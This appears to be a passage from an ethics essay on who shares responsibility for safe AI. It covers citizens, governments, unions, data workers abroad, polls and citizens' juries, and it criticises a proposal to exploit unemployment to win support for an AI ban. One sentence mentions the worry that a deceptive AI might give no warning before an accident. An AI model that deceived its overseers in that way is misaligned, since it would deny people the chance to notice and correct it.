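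Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, makes discovering problems central to what everyone owes. She builds on the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people share responsibility simply because they can reason with one another. In his view, everyone is jointly responsible for discovering problems that people could discuss, starting the discussion, and making sure somebody receives the resulting tasks. This shared responsibility comes before the duties of any particular job. For example, an engineer is responsible for testing a model because somebody gave her that task, but if nobody has been given it, the public shares responsibility for noticing.

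Buddeberg adds that being responsible includes being ready to justify one's actions to the people they affect. Those people can demand reasons, and others can demand reasons on their behalf. If the welfare office stops a claimant's payments, telling the claimant "the software flagged you" doesn't justify the decision, because it doesn't explain why the office trusted the software. Buddeberg points out that even an official who reviews each decision can't justify it if nobody understands how the system reached it. At best, the official can explain why the office uses the system.

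She thinks citizens have this responsibility both as users of AI and as members of the political public. They should examine the rules as well as the products, since a company can fully comply with an unjust rule. They should also discuss which kinds of AI people should not want at all.

This is a more plausible account of what "everyone" owes than a duty to make AI safe, because most people can ask a question even if they can't repair a model. But it has two weaknesses. Buddeberg herself worries that large companies increasingly control public debate through social media, so the discussion meant to restrain them may take place on their own platforms. She also says the duty to fight injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success. That is right if it means people shouldn't give up easily, but premise (2) gives nobody a reason to keep making demands that achieve nothing. A citizen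 whose complaints are ignored should try a journalist, a court or a union.

### A cleaner with two jobs

The responsibility Apel describes would be exhausting if everyone had to investigate everything. Buddeberg acknowledges in a footnote that we could not cope with daily life if we questioned every action, and that people's shares of responsibility vary with their power to act.

A cleaner who works nights at one hospital and mornings at another has no duty to read a company's safety report, and she would probably not learn much from it. If she sees a hospital's AI system send the wrong patient home, she should tell a nurse, because this takes two minutes and could save a life. If she votes, she can spend a little time finding out what the candidates would do about AI. If an AI system refuses her a loan, she may ask why, but she has no duty to campaign publicly about it.

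A retired statistics teacher, a journalist or a union official could reasonably do more. People with little time can pay others to investigate for them. If 90,000 members of a consumer group each gave it one hour's wages a year, it could employ about 50 full-time investigators at similar wages. Those investigators would learn far more than 90,000 people each spending an hour reading about AI.

### Personal carbon footprints

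In the 2000s the oil company BP promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint and gave people a calculator to work out their own. The calculator was useful, but critics complained that it drew attention to customers' cars and holidays and away from the company's oil. AI companies could do the same by telling users to check every answer, protect their own data and learn to spot fakes, and then blaming them for carelessness when something goes wrong.

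This objection is correct about many of the tasks that companies might give to users. A patient can't check a diagnosis that her doctor needed AI to make. It is also unreasonable to expect people in general to boycott AI. Buddeberg argues that most shoppers in rich countries could buy less cheap clothing from sweatshops without any hardship, whereas AI has become almost impossible to avoid. She adds that companies deliberately hide the human labour behind their systems, so users often don't know what they are supporting.

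A duty to demand reasons gives the company more to do. When 500 customers ask a bank why its system refused them, the bank has to find out. One test of any supposed duty of users is whether fulfilling it would leave the company with less work or more. Telling people to double-check a medical chatbot is sensible while the chatbot makes mistakes, but it does not reduce the company's duty to correct those mistakes. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi survey likewise gave developers much higher responsibility ratings than they gave the public.

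Critics of the carbon footprint sometimes miss that individuals also bear some responsibility. Someone who flies every week causes emissions, whatever the oil companies are doing. Similarly, a landlord who uses a chatbot to write 300 misleading letters to tenants can't put all the blame on the developer.

### Why governments carry much of the public's share

Citizens can only demand that a company test its models, while a government can require it. A government could also stop the two companies in the earlier game from racing by imposing a large enough fine. It can inspect records that companies would rather keep private, and it can employ specialists for years.

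Governments can also act for people who have no vote, such as children, prisoners in some countries, and everyone not yet born. They often do this badly, because future people can't vote ministers out. One remedy is to appoint someone to speak for future people. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions but can't overrule them. A similar official could ask whether a later parliament would be able to replace an AI system that a ministry wants to install.

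Citizens remain partly responsible for safe AI even after they delegate regulation to the state. Voters still have to notice whether the regulator is doing its job, and they need to watch governments because governments use AI themselves. A police force that buys a face-recognition system has a reason to want weak rules about face recognition. Buddeberg raises a more serious concern, that nothing guarantees military AI will stay in the right hands.

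### Brussels, Illinois and Washington

The European Union has the broadest powers so far. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers still leave gaps, including on liability for AI. Buddeberg notes that the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on this in 2025.

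Illinois has passed a law that requires audits of large AI developers. Audits help because citizens can't easily check a company's safety claims from outside. But if the company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, so the state should set standards for auditors too.

The Trump administration thinks restraint is the greater danger. Its *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) argues that whichever country has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages, and that America could lose that position through burdensome regulation. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

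This argument has some force against a rule that costs a lot and prevents little, or against 50 states that each demand a different form. It is much weaker against a requirement to test whether a model can break into hospitals. An attack by an American model can harm American hospitals too, and a country gains little from winning a race with a product it can't control. If the administration prefers one national rule to many state ones, it has a duty to provide one. The White House accord is voluntary, so it does not fulfill that duty.

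### Whom the public holds responsible

Americans mostly assign responsibility for dealing with AI to companies and government together. In a May 2026 survey of 1,002 registered voters, 54% said the technology industry should have "a great deal" of responsibility, 51% said so of the federal government and 39% of state governments (Fox News, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). The margin of error is three points, so the gap between industry and the federal government may be due to chance. Fox News gives no figure for ordinary users, so the result does not show how much responsibility people think they bear themselves.

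A YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September found that people want companies and government to manage AI together (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that month, most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

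Poll answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. When Reuters/Ipsos asked which was more important, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Yet CBS News reports that most Americans also think the country must develop AI faster than China. These results are compatible, since someone can want both and still prefer safety if forced to choose. But politicians could claim public support for opposite policies by quoting only one of them. Gallup made the trade-off explicit in a spring 2025 survey of 3,128 adults, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development.

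People also doubt the institutions they want to rely on. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported that two-thirds of 2,064 adults surveyed in May 2026 thought government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that people use AI appropriately. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported little confidence in either party's ability to manage AI. If the government lacks the staff or knowledge to regulate AI, voters can press it to acquire them.

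Like the Delphi survey, polls can't settle who is responsible, but they are better evidence of what people would consent to. Even that evidence is limited, because most respondents answer without having studied the subject. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, but following the news falls far short of the informed vote Häggström wants.

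Citizens' assemblies try to fix this by bringing together a small group chosen to resemble the population, letting them question experts, and asking for a considered judgment. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two small assemblies, known as citizens' juries, that met in Manchester and Coventry in 2019, each with 18 members and lasting five days. The jurors chose between systems that were more accurate and systems that could better explain their decisions. They generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For screening job applicants and for decisions in criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy.

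The jurors' willingness to give up explanations in medicine is consistent with Buddeberg's argument, because they could still demand that the hospital justify using the system, for example by showing that it misses fewer strokes than doctors do. The juries also show that people without technical training can make distinctions that a general rule such as "AI must always explain itself" would miss. But thirty-six people can't consent on the country's behalf, and the exercise took each of them a week. Governments should use such juries for a few important questions and say publicly why they accept or reject the answers.

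### Should workers demand a ban?

The public might have more power if it organised around jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, start from the argument that humanity may need a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research to survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had suggested letting AI accidents happen and using them to win support for a ban, which Sterri and Skjelbred find ethically doubtful and impractical. A small accident looks like a fault that engineers can fix, a very large one may come too late, and a deceptive AI might give no warning.

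Sterri and Skjelbred propose using unemployment to build support for an international ban. If AI replaces workers quickly in many countries, labour movements could demand one. Unions have far more members than AI safety groups, and small businesses might join them. But the plan depends on rapid job losses. If jobs disappear gradually, politicians can offer small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for not learning new skills. So Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation in the short run, and oppose policies that soften it, such as taxes on AI, job protection and a basic income.

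They acknowledge that mass unemployment could help authoritarian parties, increase tension between countries, and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. They call their strategy "at the very least, ethically dubious", but think it is better than exploiting accidents. Their reason is that society normally allows firms to replace workers with machines, partly because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run.

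That defence covers an employer who buys a machine to cut costs, but not a campaigner who opposes help for the workers he hopes to recruit so that they will be angrier. The campaigner uses their suffering as a means without their agreement, which is very close to what Häggström objects to in AI companies. The plan would probably also have to stay secret. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that it is hard to lead a workers' movement after doing nothing to prevent automation, and suggest that some people might speed up automation while others build the coalition. A union that discovered this arrangement would be unlikely to trust either group again.

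The more attractive half of the proposal can go ahead without the other half. Unions can campaign for limits on AI now, and many people are already willing to listen. CBS News reports that people who want the government to restrict AI are especially worried about jobs. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

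A union's interests still differ from the public's interest in safety. A union might oppose a harmless payroll program because it replaces workers, yet accept a model that can design a virus because it threatens no jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves worry that a labour-led ban could also stop research on alignment. Workers are entitled to press for a ban, but governments should regulate AI systems according to how dangerous they are and deal with unemployment directly.

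### Countries with little say

A Kenyan can't vote in the elections that decide how America regulates OpenAI, although a dangerous model could harm her as easily as it could harm a Californian. She may also have helped build it. Buddeberg draws on *Feeding the Machine* (2024), by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, to describe the people who prepare training data, particularly in East Africa and South-East Asia. Many work extremely long hours on very short contracts, for pay at or below subsistence level.

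The workers' governments have a duty to protect them but limited power to do it. The work needs little equipment, so a company can move it to another country if one government raises the minimum wage. Neighbouring countries face the same problem as competing AI companies, and they could also solve it by agreeing on common standards. Buddeberg also supports unions that cross borders. The workers know their conditions best, but Buddeberg notes that Young recognised that victims of injustice often need material support from people who are better off.

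Most of the duty falls on the companies and on the states that can control them. A government's duty to stop its companies from endangering people extends to people in other countries, just as a factory must not poison a river even if the village downstream is across a border. In the Fox News survey, 51% of American voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and 49% preferred it to act independently. Even a country that acts independently could require its companies to test models in their customers' languages, and let foreigners sue when those models harm them.

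European rules may protect some people outside Europe, because companies sometimes find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere. Buddeberg mentions this possibility, known as the Brussels effect. Kenyans would then have better protection but still no say in the rules. Their own government, as a customer, can get them some influence. Before it puts an AI system in its courts or hospitals, it can insist on seeing the test results, keeping its own records and being able to switch the system off.
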